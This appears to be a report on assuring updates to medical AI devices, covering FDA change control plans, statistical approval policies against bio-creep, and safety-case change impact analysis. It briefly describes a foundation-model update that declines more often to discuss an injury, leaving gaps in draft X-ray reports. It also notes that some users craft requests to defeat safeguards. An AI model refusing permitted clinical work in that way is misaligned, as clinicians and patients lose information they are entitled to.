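| NIH | Stanford | 0.727 → 0.809 | 0.835 → 0.739 |
| NIH | Beth Israel | 0.645 → 0.883 | 0.835 → 0.691 |

Retraining always improved performance at the new hospital but worsened it at the old one, and the average loss (0.176) was more than twice the average gain (0.075). Freezing the model doesn't solve the problem either, because the NIH model scored only 0.645 at Beth Israel before retraining and would be of little use there.

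Wu and colleagues retrained in the simplest way, by continuing training on the new hospital's images alone. González and colleagues call the damage this can do catastrophic forgetting and recommend, among other remedies, mixing saved examples from earlier hospitals into the new training data. That might have prevented much of the loss, if privacy law let the maker keep the old images. Wu and colleagues' experiment covers only one condition, one type of model and three hospitals, so the size of the loss may be different in commercial products.

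A maker could accept the differences and give each hospital its own version, which the FDA's guidance allows if local conditions justify it. A version used only at Beth Israel does not need to work at NIH. But the maker must test each version separately, and a small hospital may not have enough cases for a conclusive result. The FDA's 2024 briefing also says that site-specific versions make monitoring after release more complex.

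### Devices that generate text

All the devices described so far produce a limited kind of output, such as an alarm or a measurement. A device built on a generative model may accept almost any question and reply in free text, so its output can go beyond the intended use even when the maker has not changed that use. The FDA's 2024 briefing gives the example of software meant to summarise a conversation between a patient and a health professional. If the model adds a diagnosis that did not come up in the conversation, the software has in effect begun to diagnose.

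This makes it hard to write a PCCP, because every change in the plan has to stay within the intended use and pass a test agreed in advance. The briefing says that slightly rewording a request can change the response, and that it is unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input. It suggests supplementing tests before release with monitoring afterwards. It also suggests narrowing the problem so that existing numerical tests can still apply, for example by controlling the types of input and output or using a model built for one topic. A report generator that can only choose from a fixed list of findings would be easier to cover with a plan than one that writes freely.

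The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee first met on 20 and 21 November 2024. FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 1* (2024) lists the topics as performance evaluation before release, risk management and monitoring after release. On 6 November 2025 the committee discussed generative AI devices for mental health. Its chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

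In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, with 26 questions and comments due by 19 October. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) reports that the agency is considering a "competency-based approach" modelled on how clinicians qualify. Examiners use structured assessments to test a doctor's knowledge and reasoning, rather than testing her on every case she might meet. According to the article, such a system would almost certainly need new legislation.

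The comparison with doctors is weakest for updates. A doctor will know much the same medicine two months after passing an examination, but the X-ray models lost much of their skill in one round of retraining. The FDA could therefore infer little about the next version from a competency test unless the maker repeated the test, and the agency would still have to decide which results from the previous version count.

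### When another company changes the model

Many makers of generative devices will build on a foundation model, a general-purpose model from another company. FDA guidance on off-the-shelf software already covers a similar arrangement, in which the device maker generally gives up control over how the component changes but remains responsible for the device's safety. The 2024 briefing warns that a maker may know little about a foundation model's design or training data, and that changes in those data could bias the device or affect its intended use.

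A company's software might draft X-ray reports by sending each image to a model on a supplier's servers. If the supplier replaces the model, the software produces different reports even though the company has not changed its code. The company cannot follow a PCCP for a change that it discovers only after the new model is in use on patients. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) mentions refusals and output format among the things that a third-party model can affect. For example, a new version that declines more often to discuss an injury could leave gaps in a report without stating anything false.

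The maker can reduce the problem by insisting on a fixed version and testing its successor before switching. Once the supplier withdraws the old version, the maker has to switch or stop selling the device. The maker would have more control if it ran its own copy of a model with published parameters, but it could not then count on the supplier for improvements or corrections.

The FDA's 2026 discussion paper treats updates by a third-party developer as a separate source of change, alongside the device maker's own updates and "ongoing model evolution" (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). The ideas under discussion include contracts, technical controls and voluntary master files (Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper*, 2026). A master file would let a model's developer give information directly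 to the FDA without sharing it with every device maker. Filing one would not authorise the model for any medical use, and device makers would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness themselves (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The file would also need updating whenever the model changed, so that reviewers would not be relying on information about an old version.

The FDA has not settled any of this. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments, with widely varying advice. Rick Abramson, director of the agency's Digital Health Center of Excellence, has said the goal is "formal policy guidance", according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

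In 2026 the FDA gave Breakthrough Device designation to at least two generative AI systems that draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to check: Cognita Chest X-Ray in March and Aidoc's First Read, announced in June. The designation is meant to speed development and review. It does not permit a company to sell the device or show whether the FDA would accept a change control plan for either product. There appears to be no public count of authorised generative devices with such a plan.

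## Approving a long series of updates without losing performance

A manufacturer that retrains an alarm model every three months under one change control plan will test forty updates in ten years. A test that works for a single update can fail over such a series, because the performance losses allowed at each update add up, and so do the chances of error.

Suppose the original model has a sensitivity of 0.90, and each update may be up to 0.02 worse than the version before it. Sensitivity can then fall to 0.88 after the first update, 0.86 after the second and 0.80 after the fifth. At 0.80, the device misses twice as many emergencies as the one the FDA authorised, even though each update was correctly found to be within the limit. If the maker compares each update with the original instead, the rule never permits a sensitivity below 0.88, however many updates follow.

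A fixed comparison does not remove chance errors. Suppose a test wrongly approves an unacceptable update 5% of the time. If a maker puts 20 unacceptable updates through independent tests, the probability of at least one wrong approval is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Few makers would propose 20 bad updates in a row, but even ten bad ones among many good ones give about a 40% chance of a wrong approval. A stricter test would lower these figures, but it would also reject more good updates unless the maker collected more data.

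### What an approval policy is

The gradual loss in the first example is called bio-creep, a term from drug trials. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied bio-creep in software, where they expect the danger to be greater because changes are quick and easy to release. They were responding to a 2019 FDA discussion paper that did not specify how an algorithm change protocol should decide which updates to accept.

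In their model, the developer proposes a new version at each time step. It may be better or worse than the current one, and the developer may have designed it using earlier test results. New labelled patient data also arrive at each step. An approval policy is a rule, fixed in advance, that uses all the data, proposals and decisions so far to determine which version is now approved. Formally, it is a sequence of functions A_1, A_2, and so on, where the value of A_t is the approved version's number, from 0 (the original) to t − 1. The value never goes down, since Feng and colleagues assume that companies do not want to go back to an older version.

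The policy also needs a definition of an acceptable change. Let m_k stand for a device's score on measure k, such as sensitivity or specificity, and ε_k for the margin on that measure. Replacing version f with version f′ is acceptable if:

- m_k(f′) ≥ m_k(f) − ε_k for every measure, and
- m_k(f′) > m_k(f) for at least one measure.

The second condition rules out an update that only makes performance worse, but it does not stop bio-creep. With a margin of 0.05, an update may lose 0.025 in sensitivity if it gains 0.0125 in specificity. The next update may then lose 0.025 in specificity and gain 0.0125 in sensitivity. Both updates are acceptable, but together they leave the device 0.0125 worse on both measures.

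Feng and colleagues consider three simple policies. "Blind" approves everything. "Reset" tests each proposal against the version currently approved, the rule that let sensitivity fall to 0.80 in the first example. "Baseline" tests each proposal against the original. This limits the total loss but does not protect improvements. If updates have raised sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.96, Baseline will still allow a fall to 0.88. The rule on predicates in section 515C(c) has the same weakness. Feng and colleagues note that a manufacturer might still defend Baseline because current law only requires a device to do better than care without it.

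### Two policies that limit errors

The first error rate that Feng and colleagues set out to control is the expected Bad Approval Count (BAC). An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable relative to *any* version approved earlier, so the count includes bio-creep. It covers the latest W time steps:

BAC_W(T) = expected number of bad approvals from step T − W to step T

This number is also an upper limit on the probability of at least one bad approval in that window. The aACP-BAC policy (aACP stands for "automatic algorithmic change protocol") combines three techniques to keep the number below a chosen limit, alpha.

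The first is group-sequential testing. Patient data arrive in batches. A developer who checks the result after every batch and stops at the first good one has many chances to pass by luck. A group-sequential test fixes the number of checks in advance and divides the permitted error among them. The policy drops any proposal that exceeds its maximum waiting time.

The list of approved versions can grow while a test is running. Suppose versions 1 and 2 are both being tested against the original when version 1 passes. Version 2 must now be acceptable relative to version 1 as well, but its test did not include that comparison. Gate-keeping solves this by ordering the comparisons from the oldest version to the newest, including versions that the policy might approve in the meantime. A proposal moves to the next comparison only if it passes the previous one. Each comparison can use the full error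 allowance, with no correction for multiple comparisons, because a bad proposal must pass the first comparison it should fail, and the chance of that is no greater than the allowance.

Alpha-investing divides the permitted error among proposals. The policy assigns part of it to each proposal when testing starts and can reuse that part once the test drops out of the window. For example, a total of 0.2 split evenly over 15 proposals gives each about 0.013. If the window had no end, the policy could never reuse any of the error it had assigned, and the shares would shrink until almost nothing could pass, a problem known as "alpha-death". A finite window means good updates can keep passing, but the limit on error then applies to each window and not to the whole life of the device.

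Some developers improve their models so steadily that an occasional bad approval does little harm, and for them a fixed limit on the count may be too strict. The second policy, aACP-BABR, controls Bad Approval and Benchmark Ratios instead. A benchmark is an approved version that has also passed a test of superiority over the previous benchmark. The bad approval ratio is

bad approvals in the window ÷ (1 + new benchmarks in the window)

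and a similar ratio limits the number of versions wrongly declared benchmarks. Strictly, the policy controls the expected value of the top line divided by the expected value of the bottom line. Each new benchmark enlarges the error budget, so two of them within a window triple it. Feng and colleagues divide by benchmarks because a developer could run up any number of approvals by alternating between two models, each slightly better than the other on one measure.

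### How the policies performed in simulations

Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times, with a margin of 0.05 on both sensitivity and specificity, a limit of 0.2 and a window of 15 steps. In the "slow decline" simulation, the developer spends 200 steps alternating between the two kinds of trade described above. In "rise and fall", the proposals improve for 15 steps, then alternate between ten steps of getting worse and ten of getting better. In "growing data", the developer retrains the same kind of model on data from more and more patients.

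| Policy | Slow decline: final sensitivity | Rise and fall: final sensitivity | Rise and fall: highest BAC | Growing data: average sensitivity over the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0 | 0.574 |
| Blind | not shown | 0.711 | 15.0 | 0.922 |
| Reset | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.02 | 0.840 |
| Baseline | 0.779 | 0.749 | 6.3 | 0.845 |
| aACP-BAC | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0 | 0.825 |
| aACP-BABR | 0.777 | 0.799 | 0 | 0.825 |

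Reset approved about nine updates during the slow decline and lost seven points of sensitivity, while aACP-BAC approved about one and lost one point. Baseline did well during the decline but failed when quality rose and fell, approving about 42 updates and ending five points below the controlled policies. Reset did slightly better than the controlled policies in that simulation. Each simple policy is therefore safe only with some developers, and a regulator that approves one in advance doesn't know which kind of developer it will face.

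The controlled policies bring improvements to patients more slowly. When retraining on more data kept improving the model, all the updating policies ended at a sensitivity of about 0.95, but aACP-BAC averaged 0.825 over the run, against 0.922 for approving every update. Feng and colleagues conclude that the protection comes without a substantial sacrifice. That is fair if the alternative is Reset (0.840), but less so if the developer is known to be reliable.

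Feng and colleagues also tested what happens when the patient population changes. In the hardest case, the proposed version was worse on average but better at certain times, and aACP-BAC approved it when it happened to look good. Sensitivity ended at 0.633, compared with 0.773 for a device that was never updated. The final figure depends on when the simulation stopped, but average sensitivity over the run was also lower (0.687 against 0.712). They say that even with a constant population, their policies cannot control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that experts could review the device thoroughly every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling updates in between.

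### When the patient population changes

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) addresses approval when the patient population changes. Earlier methods assume an opponent who can choose the worst possible data at each step. Feng found them too conservative for hospitals, where patient data are not chosen to make the software fail. Their guarantees are too wide to be useful over realistic periods. The guarantees also ensure only that the approved versions will perform nearly as well as the best sequence of versions the developer proposed, and all of those could be poor.

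Feng makes the milder assumption that the population changes by a limited amount at a time, so that no version's average loss (a penalty for wrong predictions) rises by more than a known amount from one period to the next. The population may still change in response to the software, for example as doctors come to trust it. The software may also abstain from a prediction for a fixed penalty, δ, such as the cost of sending the patient to a human expert.

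The learning-to-approve method runs several approval policies side by side, from always abstaining to approving every update, and gives more weight to those with lower recent losses. With suitable settings, the expected average loss over the whole period is at most δ + ε, where ε is an agreed margin. On average, the device should therefore do no more than slightly worse than referring every patient to an expert. In one calculation with δ at 0.15, the older and newer theories both guaranteed a limit of 0.30, but the newer one let the method adjust its weights nearly three times as fast, so it approves good updates sooner.

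In four simulated settings, a version that chose among 12 policies matched or beat the best of the four fixed policies in the comparison. Feng then used the records of over 40,000 intensive care patients from 2009 to 2019 to predict deaths in hospital. An unchanged model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10, whereas learning to approve kept the average at about 0.08. Blind approval did better still, at 0.075, because the population changed slowly and retraining usually helped. When the task was to predict a Yelp reviewer's rating from the text, an unchanged model's average error grew from 0.85 to 1.15 stars over about ten years.

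The guarantee covers the average over time, so the device can still perform badly in some months if it does well in others. It also covers only one measure of performance and requires correct labels for a representative sample of current patients at every step.

### Using the same test set again

The policies described so far use new patient data for each test, but labelled medical data are expensive, so makers would like to use one test set for many updates. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), Feng, Pennello and colleagues, a team that included four FDA researchers, simulated how this can lead to wrong approvals. The simulated developer made small changes to a model, tested them on the same 100 cases and built on whichever changes passed. The original model was already the best possible, so all 50 proposals were unacceptable. Testing each one with a 10%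 error rate led to at least one wrong approval in 75% of runs. By the end, the AUC appeared from the tests to have risen by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

Their remedy starts by telling the developer only whether an update passed. The developer's next proposal can then depend on the test set only through a series of yes-or-no answers. Because each proposal can vary with the earlier answers, 15 updates give 2^15 − 1, or 32,767, possible tests. Dividing a 10% error allowance equally among them (a Bonferroni correction) leaves about 0.0003% for each. This prevents overfitting but also blocks many good updates.

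Feng and colleagues make the correction for repeated testing less strict by passing an approved update's share of the allowance on to later tests. They also account for the similarity between successive models, whose chance errors largely coincide. In their most effective method, the developer specifies a hypothetical updating procedure in advance, and the correction becomes milder the more closely the real updates resemble those the procedure would produce. In a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 opportunities to update, this method approved 5.5 updates on average and reached an AUC of 0.80, while the plain Bonferroni correction approved two and reached 0.75. The gains were smaller on real intensive care data. The result still gives a statistical argument for specifying changes in advance, as a PCCP does, because predictable updates need less correction.

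Some developers can generate new test data for every update. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) studies AI agents that analyse data and reach a yes-or-no conclusion, such as whether a test drug delivers its active substance to the body in the same way as a reference product. It uses simulated trials in which the correct answer is no, so every yes is an error. Update number r gets a share of the total error budget proportional to 1/r². The first update gets about 61% and the tenth about 0.6%, and the total stays within the budget however many updates there are. Shrinking allowances would normally lead to alpha-death, but this method avoids it because simulated trials are easy to generate and the number needed grows only with the logarithm of r.

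In two examples with a target error rate of 5%, the actual rates reached 9.8% and 18.3% when the developer released every update unchecked. With the checks, error rates stayed at or below 4.5%, and the agents kept 82% and 96% of the best valid updates' ability to detect true effects. The guarantee holds only for the kinds of trial that Sun and colleagues simulated.

### Showing that an update is no worse

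Developers can also undermine a good policy by releasing a new model whenever tests find no significant harm. Many would do this, but a small or noisy test seldom finds significant harm. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated an update that was slightly worse than the permitted margin for one of 32 groups of users, with 512 test cases per group. The update passed in 99.7% of trials under a rule that rejected it only if tests found significant harm, compared with 2.6% under a non-inferiority test, which requires evidence that the loss is within the margin.

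The stricter test needs far more data. When Zhang and colleagues applied a version of it to small models that classify handwritten digits, no replacement passed, even when the proposed models were more accurate on average. The researchers had only 35 to 37 test cases per digit. With their margin of 0.03 and a 5% error rate, their formula would require about 6,700 cases of each digit to approve a model that scored the same as the old one. Other formulas need fewer cases, but a developer who wants to protect many small groups of users will often have too little data to reach a verdict.

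In *Pay Only for Disagreement*, Balachandran (2026) reduces the number of labels needed by running the old and new models on the same inputs and labelling only the cases where their answers differ. In his experiments, updates that needed labels took a median of 327, compared with 2,906 when he labelled every case. His method also limits the chance of ever issuing a false verdict by spreading one error budget over an unlimited series of updates. He argues that this rules out bio-creep, but each verdict means only that an update is within the margin of the version before it, so five correct verdicts could still take sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.80. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that tolerances accumulate in this way, and suggest using a fixed reference version or limiting the total loss. The choice of reference will also matter in the EU, where a provider may compare a model with an accepted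 "safe reference model".

### What the guarantees assume

All these methods need a measure of performance that keeps the same meaning across updates, test data that was not used to develop the update, and a defined population to draw test cases from. A maker of patient monitoring software can supply all three, at some expense, by following a protocol like the one in the FDA's example.

Independent test data are the easiest of the three to obtain for a general-purpose model. A developer can pay people to write new questions, keep those questions out of training and limit what its engineers learn from the results.

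A stable measure is harder to find when the output is free text, because someone has to judge each answer. Balachandran's theory does not cover judged text. Developers often use another language model as the judge, and replacing that model can change the scores even if the product stays the same. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA's guidance on change control plans sets no validation thresholds for such judges. It can also be unclear how large a loss in performance to allow. *Operon-S1* (2026), which tests a controller for biomedical AI agents, derives its non-inferiority margin from how much the baseline's score varies between runs. A noisier baseline therefore gets a wider margin, whether or not users could tolerate the loss.

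The population is the hardest to supply. A general-purpose model has no intended use that defines its users, and the mix of requests changes whenever a company builds it into a new product. An average over many uses can also hide a failure in one of them. Sun and colleagues cite a hypothesis-testing agent whose developers swapped one Claude model for another. On one benchmark, the rate at which it reported nonexistent effects rose from 8% to 78%, against a target of 10%. Developers can test important uses separately, but Zhang and colleagues' guarantee covers only groups of cases named in advance.

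Some users also choose their requests to defeat the model's safeguards. Feng could assume no such opponent because patients do not behave this way, and this milder assumption made Feng's guarantee useful. The assumption does not hold for a general-purpose model's resistance to misuse.

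## Tracing a change through a safety case

A statistical test can show whether a new version still performs well enough on a chosen measure, but engineers must first do a change impact analysis to find the claims that need testing. If the product has a safety case, they can do this by following the links in its argument from the changed part to the claims that depend on it.

Kelly and McDermid developed a procedure for tracing a change through a safety case after talking to safety engineers at Rolls-Royce. The engineers were maintaining long text documents in which a small change could affect claims many pages away. They had trouble recognizing when a minor change mattered, and more trouble finding its indirect effects. The procedure uses a GSN diagram to trace the effects of a change.

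### Five steps

The owner of a safety case first has to recognise a challenge to it. The challenge may come from outside the product. After a thrust reverser deployed in flight on a Lauda Air airliner, for example, aviation authorities added a rule about inadvertent deployment. Operators of Britain's Magnox nuclear reactors wanted to run them for longer than originally planned, which called into question every claim that assumed the shorter life. Other challenges build up slowly, as when a component fails more often than predicted. Kelly and McDermid therefore want owners to collect operating data routinely and compare them with the safety case.

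In the second step, an engineer finds the element of the argument that the challenge affects directly and marks it with a cross. If experience contradicts the failure rates in an analysis, the cross goes on that piece of evidence. If pilots start flying an aircraft outside its stated operating limits, the cross goes on the context element that lists those limits.

The third step is to follow the links from the cross. A challenge to a claim or a piece of evidence spreads upwards to the claims that rely on it, downwards to whatever supports it, and sideways to its context. A challenge to a context or assumption also reaches everything beneath the claim it belongs to.

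These rules are deliberately pessimistic. They list elements that the change *might* affect, and an engineer then decides which of them it does affect. Kelly and McDermid recommend recording the reason for every "no impact" decision, because a wrong decision can hide all the consequences further along the chain.

Fourth, the engineer chooses a repair. The owner might accept a weaker requirement, restrict how people may use the product, gather more evidence or change the design. Any repair is itself a change, so it has to go through the same analysis. For instance, a second motor might restore a claim about a drug pump's reliability but drain the battery faster, undermining the claim about the alarm.

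In the last step, the engineer carries out the repair from the highest damaged claim down to the evidence, checking at each level whether the wording still fits.

### One change in a reactor's safety case

Kelly and McDermid demonstrate the procedure on the computer system that trips, or shuts down, a nuclear reactor. The safety case claims that the system responds in less than five seconds. One branch of the argument relies on an analysis of the code, which gives a worst case of 2.7 seconds. Another relies on tests, in which the longest response took 2.4 seconds. After the safety case is accepted, engineers discover a flaw in the software tool that did the analysis.

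The table shows how the change affects the argument. Its last column covers a second, hypothetical change, in which the owner replaces the processor with a slower one.

| Claim | After the tool flaw | After a new processor |
|---|---|---|
| The system responds in under 5 seconds | Stands, with less support | Has no valid timing evidence |
| The worst case is 2.7 seconds | Falls | Falls |
| Code analysis found the slowest path through the program | Falls | Falls |
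| Engineers have determined the input and output delays | Stands | Needs checking |
| The longest response in tests was 2.4 seconds | Stands | Describes the old hardware only |
| The system detects endless loops | Stands | Needs checking |

Because of the tool flaw, the engineer marks the timing results with a cross, and the two claims that rest on them lose their support. The challenge then reaches the five-second claim, but the test result still supports it with more than two seconds to spare. The owner could accept the weaker argument or postpone the repair. Kelly and McDermid think the best course is probably to correct the tool and repeat the analysis. If the new worst case were 2.9 seconds, the engineer would have to restate the 2.7-second claim but could keep the five-second claim unchanged.

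The argument's safety margin and diverse evidence, such as a test alongside an analysis, limited the damage. Kelly and McDermid advise building both into a safety case from the start. They compare a safety margin to a car's crumple zone because it absorbs a change before the change can spread.

Diverse evidence helps only when a change leaves one of the branches intact. A flaw in an analysis tool doesn't affect a stopwatch measurement, but a slower processor makes both timing figures out of date. Most changes that matter for reuse are of this second type, because they alter the product itself.

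### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

The new processor also exposes a weakness in the procedure. Kelly and McDermid's diagram records an assumption that the instruction times used in the code analysis are correct, so an engineer who puts a cross on that assumption will find that the analysis no longer holds. But the diagram records no assumption about the processor beside the test that supports the five-second claim. An engineer who relied on the diagram would therefore conclude that the system was still fast enough, although a careful engineer who knew how the test was done would probably spot the problem.

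Kelly and McDermid acknowledge that many safety cases leave context and assumptions implicit, so tracing a change takes a lot of investigation. They also point out that GSN shows only some of the dependencies. For example, one analysis may supply the failure rates used in another, while the diagram shows the two as separate evidence. Engineers have to identify these connections before they follow links through the argument.

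Sometimes a system has no safety case through which to trace a change. In 1988, two trains collided near Clapham Junction in London, killing 35 people and injuring nearly 500. Jaradat (2015), in *Enhancing the Maintainability of Safety Cases Using Safety Contracts*, attributes the accident to a signal failure after workers installed new wiring and did not properly terminate the old wires. British Rail had no safety case for the signalling, and its staff did not fully understand why they needed to check the wires after such work. Jaradat suggests that a safety case might have helped by explaining this, though only if the people writing it had thought of the old wires.

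### What the vehicle standards require

Carmakers must deal with such problems under ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. ISO's *Road vehicles* covers change management from the request through analysis, evaluation and implementation to documentation. When a manufacturer changes a system released before the standard was published, ISO (2018) lets the manufacturer tailor the safety work to the change, so a small change need not trigger the entire process.

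The standard's impact analysis applies to reused parts as well as modified ones. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Change Management With Impact Analysis During Safety-Critical IP And SoC Development*, the maker has to confirm that a reused part meets its safety requirements in its new setting. A brake controller moved unchanged from a small car to a van would therefore need an analysis.

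UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products such as self-driving vehicles, relies more heavily on the safety case. According to UL, its publisher, the case must show an appropriate level of safety for the first version of the vehicle and for each software update. The standard sets no minimum number of test miles, but the maker must argue that its combination of analysis, simulation, closed-course testing and road testing is good enough.

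*Safety Case Maintenance* (2021), by Cârlan, Gallina and Soima, reviews these duties and the research on how to carry them out. Both standards require the maker to analyse the impact of a change and then update the safety case. UL 4600 requires this after any change to the design and when the intended operating environment changes. Neither standard explains how to do it, and Cârlan and colleagues report that engineers in industry still work by hand, which is slow and error-prone.

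Under the *Process Requirements* of Eclipse S-CORE, an open-source project for vehicle software, developers link each document to related ones by hand and follow specified links after a change. If a stakeholder's requirement changes, they must examine the feature requirements derived from it, but they need not re-examine the stakeholder's requirement when a feature requirement changes. This leaves fewer items to examine than Kelly and McDermid's rules, under which developers follow links in both directions.

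S-CORE's developers also do not follow the links between requirements and tests, because they expect automated tests to fail if a change has broken something. This saves a lot of work when the tests are sensitive to the change, but it would miss a test that still passes but no longer measures what it used to, such as the pump's battery test after the switch to a different type of cell.

### How much change a claim can withstand

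A link shows that a change could affect a claim, but not by how much. *Supporting Change Impact Analysis in System Architecture Design* gives this as a reason engineers cannot automate impact analysis with links alone. They also need information to judge the size of the effect.

Jaradat gets some of that information from fault trees. A fault tree is a diagram that starts with a dangerous event and works down through the combinations of failures that could cause it. An "or" gate means any one of the failures below it is enough, and an "and" gate means they must all happen. If engineers know the probability of each basic failure, they can calculate the probability of the dangerous event.

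Suppose a drug pump can stop without warning in two ways. Either the battery runs out early and the alarm is broken, or the controller chip fails silently. In the safety case, the manufacturer claims that no more than 5 in 100,000 pumps stop without warning each year. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Failure | Present rate per 100,000 pumps a year | Highest acceptable rate if nothing else changes |
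|---|---|---|
| Battery runs out early | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Alarm is broken | 100 | 200 |
| Controller chip fails silently | 3 | 4 |

If one battery in a hundred runs out early and one alarm in a thousand is broken, both problems will occur together in about one pump in 100,000. Adding the three controller failures per 100,000 pumps gives a total of four, within the limit of five. The battery failure rate could double before the total reached five, but the controller's could rise by only a third.

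Jaradat calls an event sensitive if the smallest change in it has the largest effect on the fault tree. In this pump, the controller is the sensitive part, so an engineer replacing the controller chip needs very good evidence of the new chip's reliability. The engineer has some leeway when choosing a new battery supplier.

Engineers can do this calculation without knowing what changes will come, because a threshold applies whatever causes the extra failures. Jaradat considers it difficult to list every change a product might undergo over its life. *Using Sensitivity Analysis to Facilitate The Maintenance of Safety Cases*, by Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat, uses the results to write safety contracts, which record what a part guarantees and what it depends on, with an aircraft's wheel braking system as the worked example. Jaradat's later thesis, *Contracts-based Maintenance of Safety Cases* (2018),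 proposes comparing the thresholds with data from products in use. If 250 of every 100,000 pumps were found to have broken alarms, the owner would learn that the claim no longer held, even though nobody had changed the design.

The thresholds in the table apply to one change at a time. If the battery and alarm failure rates both doubled, four pumps per 100,000 would have both problems, and the total would be seven. Each change would look acceptable by itself, as each update can in bio-creep, so the engineers have to recalculate all the thresholds after every change.

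The calculation also assumes that batteries and alarms fail independently. If a redesign let an exhausted battery silence the alarm too, as many as 1,000 pumps per 100,000 could stop without warning, even though neither part had become less reliable. The fault tree would then be wrong, and no threshold calculated from it would reveal the error.

Cârlan and colleagues rate Jaradat's technique as accurate, meaning that it does not flag unaffected claims, but note that it works only for hardware components. A software fault is present in every copy from the first day, and engineers seldom have a failure rate for a fault they have not found.

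### Linking the argument to the design

Another approach is to connect the safety case to a model of the product, so that a computer can check one against the other. *A Method to Formally Evaluate Safety Case Arguments against a System Architecture Model* (Björnander, Land and colleagues, 2012) introduces GAGE, a tool that does this. The safety case is written in GSN and the model in AADL, a language for describing a system's hardware, its software and the connections between them.

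The example is a car's airbag system with three pressure sensors, a control unit and four inflators. The safety case includes the claim that an airbag inflates within 50 milliseconds of a sensor detecting a collision. In the model, each component has a reaction time. GAGE finds every path from a sensor to an inflator, adds the times along each and checks that the slowest path takes no more than 50 milliseconds. If that path took 48 milliseconds and a designer replaced its 5-millisecond sensor with one that took 8, the total would be 51 and GAGE would report a mismatch.

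GAGE checks every formally stated claim against the whole model each time it runs, whereas Kelly and McDermid's procedure follows the effects of a change from one claim to the next. The tool works this way because Björnander and colleagues found it hard to match one part of an argument to one part of a design, since a claim may depend on many components, each of which may matter to many other claims. Rechecking everything takes little effort when a computer does it, and no one has to decide in advance which claims a change affects.

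Björnander and colleagues tested GAGE only on the airbag example, where it correctly found that two formal claims held. They had not yet tried it on a real product but planned to test it on a display computer with eight safety functions. The tool also could not detect an argument that still referred to a component the designers had removed.

Only some claims can be written in a form a computer can check. The second airbag claim was that each component's software follows MISRA C, a set of coding rules, and the model records this as true or false. Checking some of those rules takes human judgement, so "true" may record a reviewer's opinion. Björnander and colleagues also think it takes human insight to decide how many tests to repeat after a change. The check is useful only if someone updates the model whenever the product changes.

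Fraunhofer IESE's *Bosch software development cycles* describes a similar project. Researchers converted an example system from the car supplier Bosch into a digital model that included its hazard analysis, then added links showing how a change to one part of the model would affect others.

Cârlan and colleagues found 65 papers from 2000 to 2020 describing 26 approaches to maintaining safety cases. Fifteen of the approaches identify only the elements that a change affects directly, so the engineer has to work out the rest. Most also raise false alarms. Only two, including Jaradat's, try to measure the size of an effect.

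None of the 26 dealt with a change in the assumptions about a product's setting. When such an assumption changes, an engineer must manually review every argument that depends on it. Cârlan and Gallina (2020) began to address this in *Enhancing State-of-the-art Safety Case Patterns to Support Change Impact Analysis*. They designed safety case templates in which authors record the features of the setting that they expect to change, and tried them on a simplified airbag system.

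### The case against incremental assurance

*Is Current Incremental Safety Assurance Sound?* (Cassano, Grigorova and colleagues, 2015) argues, for two reasons, that the usual way of reusing safety evidence, keeping the old material and examining only the altered part, is unsound. The method seems natural because engineers improve most products in small steps, keeping what works and altering one part at a time.

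In classical logic, if two sets of premises each prove a conclusion, together they prove both conclusions. Safety arguments lack this property because new information can defeat them. One argument may show that nurses can hear a pump's alarm from the corridor. Another may show that a quiet mode at night helps patients sleep without affecting how the pump delivers the drug. Each argument is convincing alone, but the quiet mode defeats the first because nurses may no longer hear the alarm from the corridor.

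Their second reason is that safety is a property of the whole system. A replacement part may meet the same specification as the old one but interact differently with the other parts. Anyone who swaps a part therefore has to reassess the complete design as well as the part.

In one of the two cases Cassano and colleagues use to support their argument, General Motors recalled 2.6 million cars because the ignition switch could slip from "run" to "accessory" while the car was moving, for example when it hit a bump. A small part inside the switch provided too little resistance to hold the key in place. When the switch slipped, the engine cut out, and in some cars the power steering, anti-lock brakes and airbags also stopped working. Cassano and colleagues infer that the requirements for the car's software assumed that a car in accessory mode was stationary, an assumption the weak switch made false.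 Disabling the airbags in that mode made sense under this assumption, since an airbag that goes off in a parked car can injure people getting in or out.

The other case is an all-metal hip implant that DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson company, introduced in 2005. The FDA cleared it through a 510(k) based on an earlier implant made of metal and plastic, without new clinical trials. As the new implant wore, it released metal particles into patients' blood and tissue. Its chain of predicates went back more than fifty years through 95 devices. Cassano and colleagues suspect that many small changes had added up to a new hazard.

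Both cases show the danger of looking only at the altered part. They are weaker evidence against tracing a change through the whole system because, as Cassano and colleagues acknowledge, nobody had done that. They accept that reuse can be sound if engineers can trace a change's effects across the entire system. To support this, they want an explicit safety case that records what each piece of evidence guarantees and relies on. They also concede that incremental assurance seems to go well when experienced engineers pay enough attention, but outsiders cannot check this.

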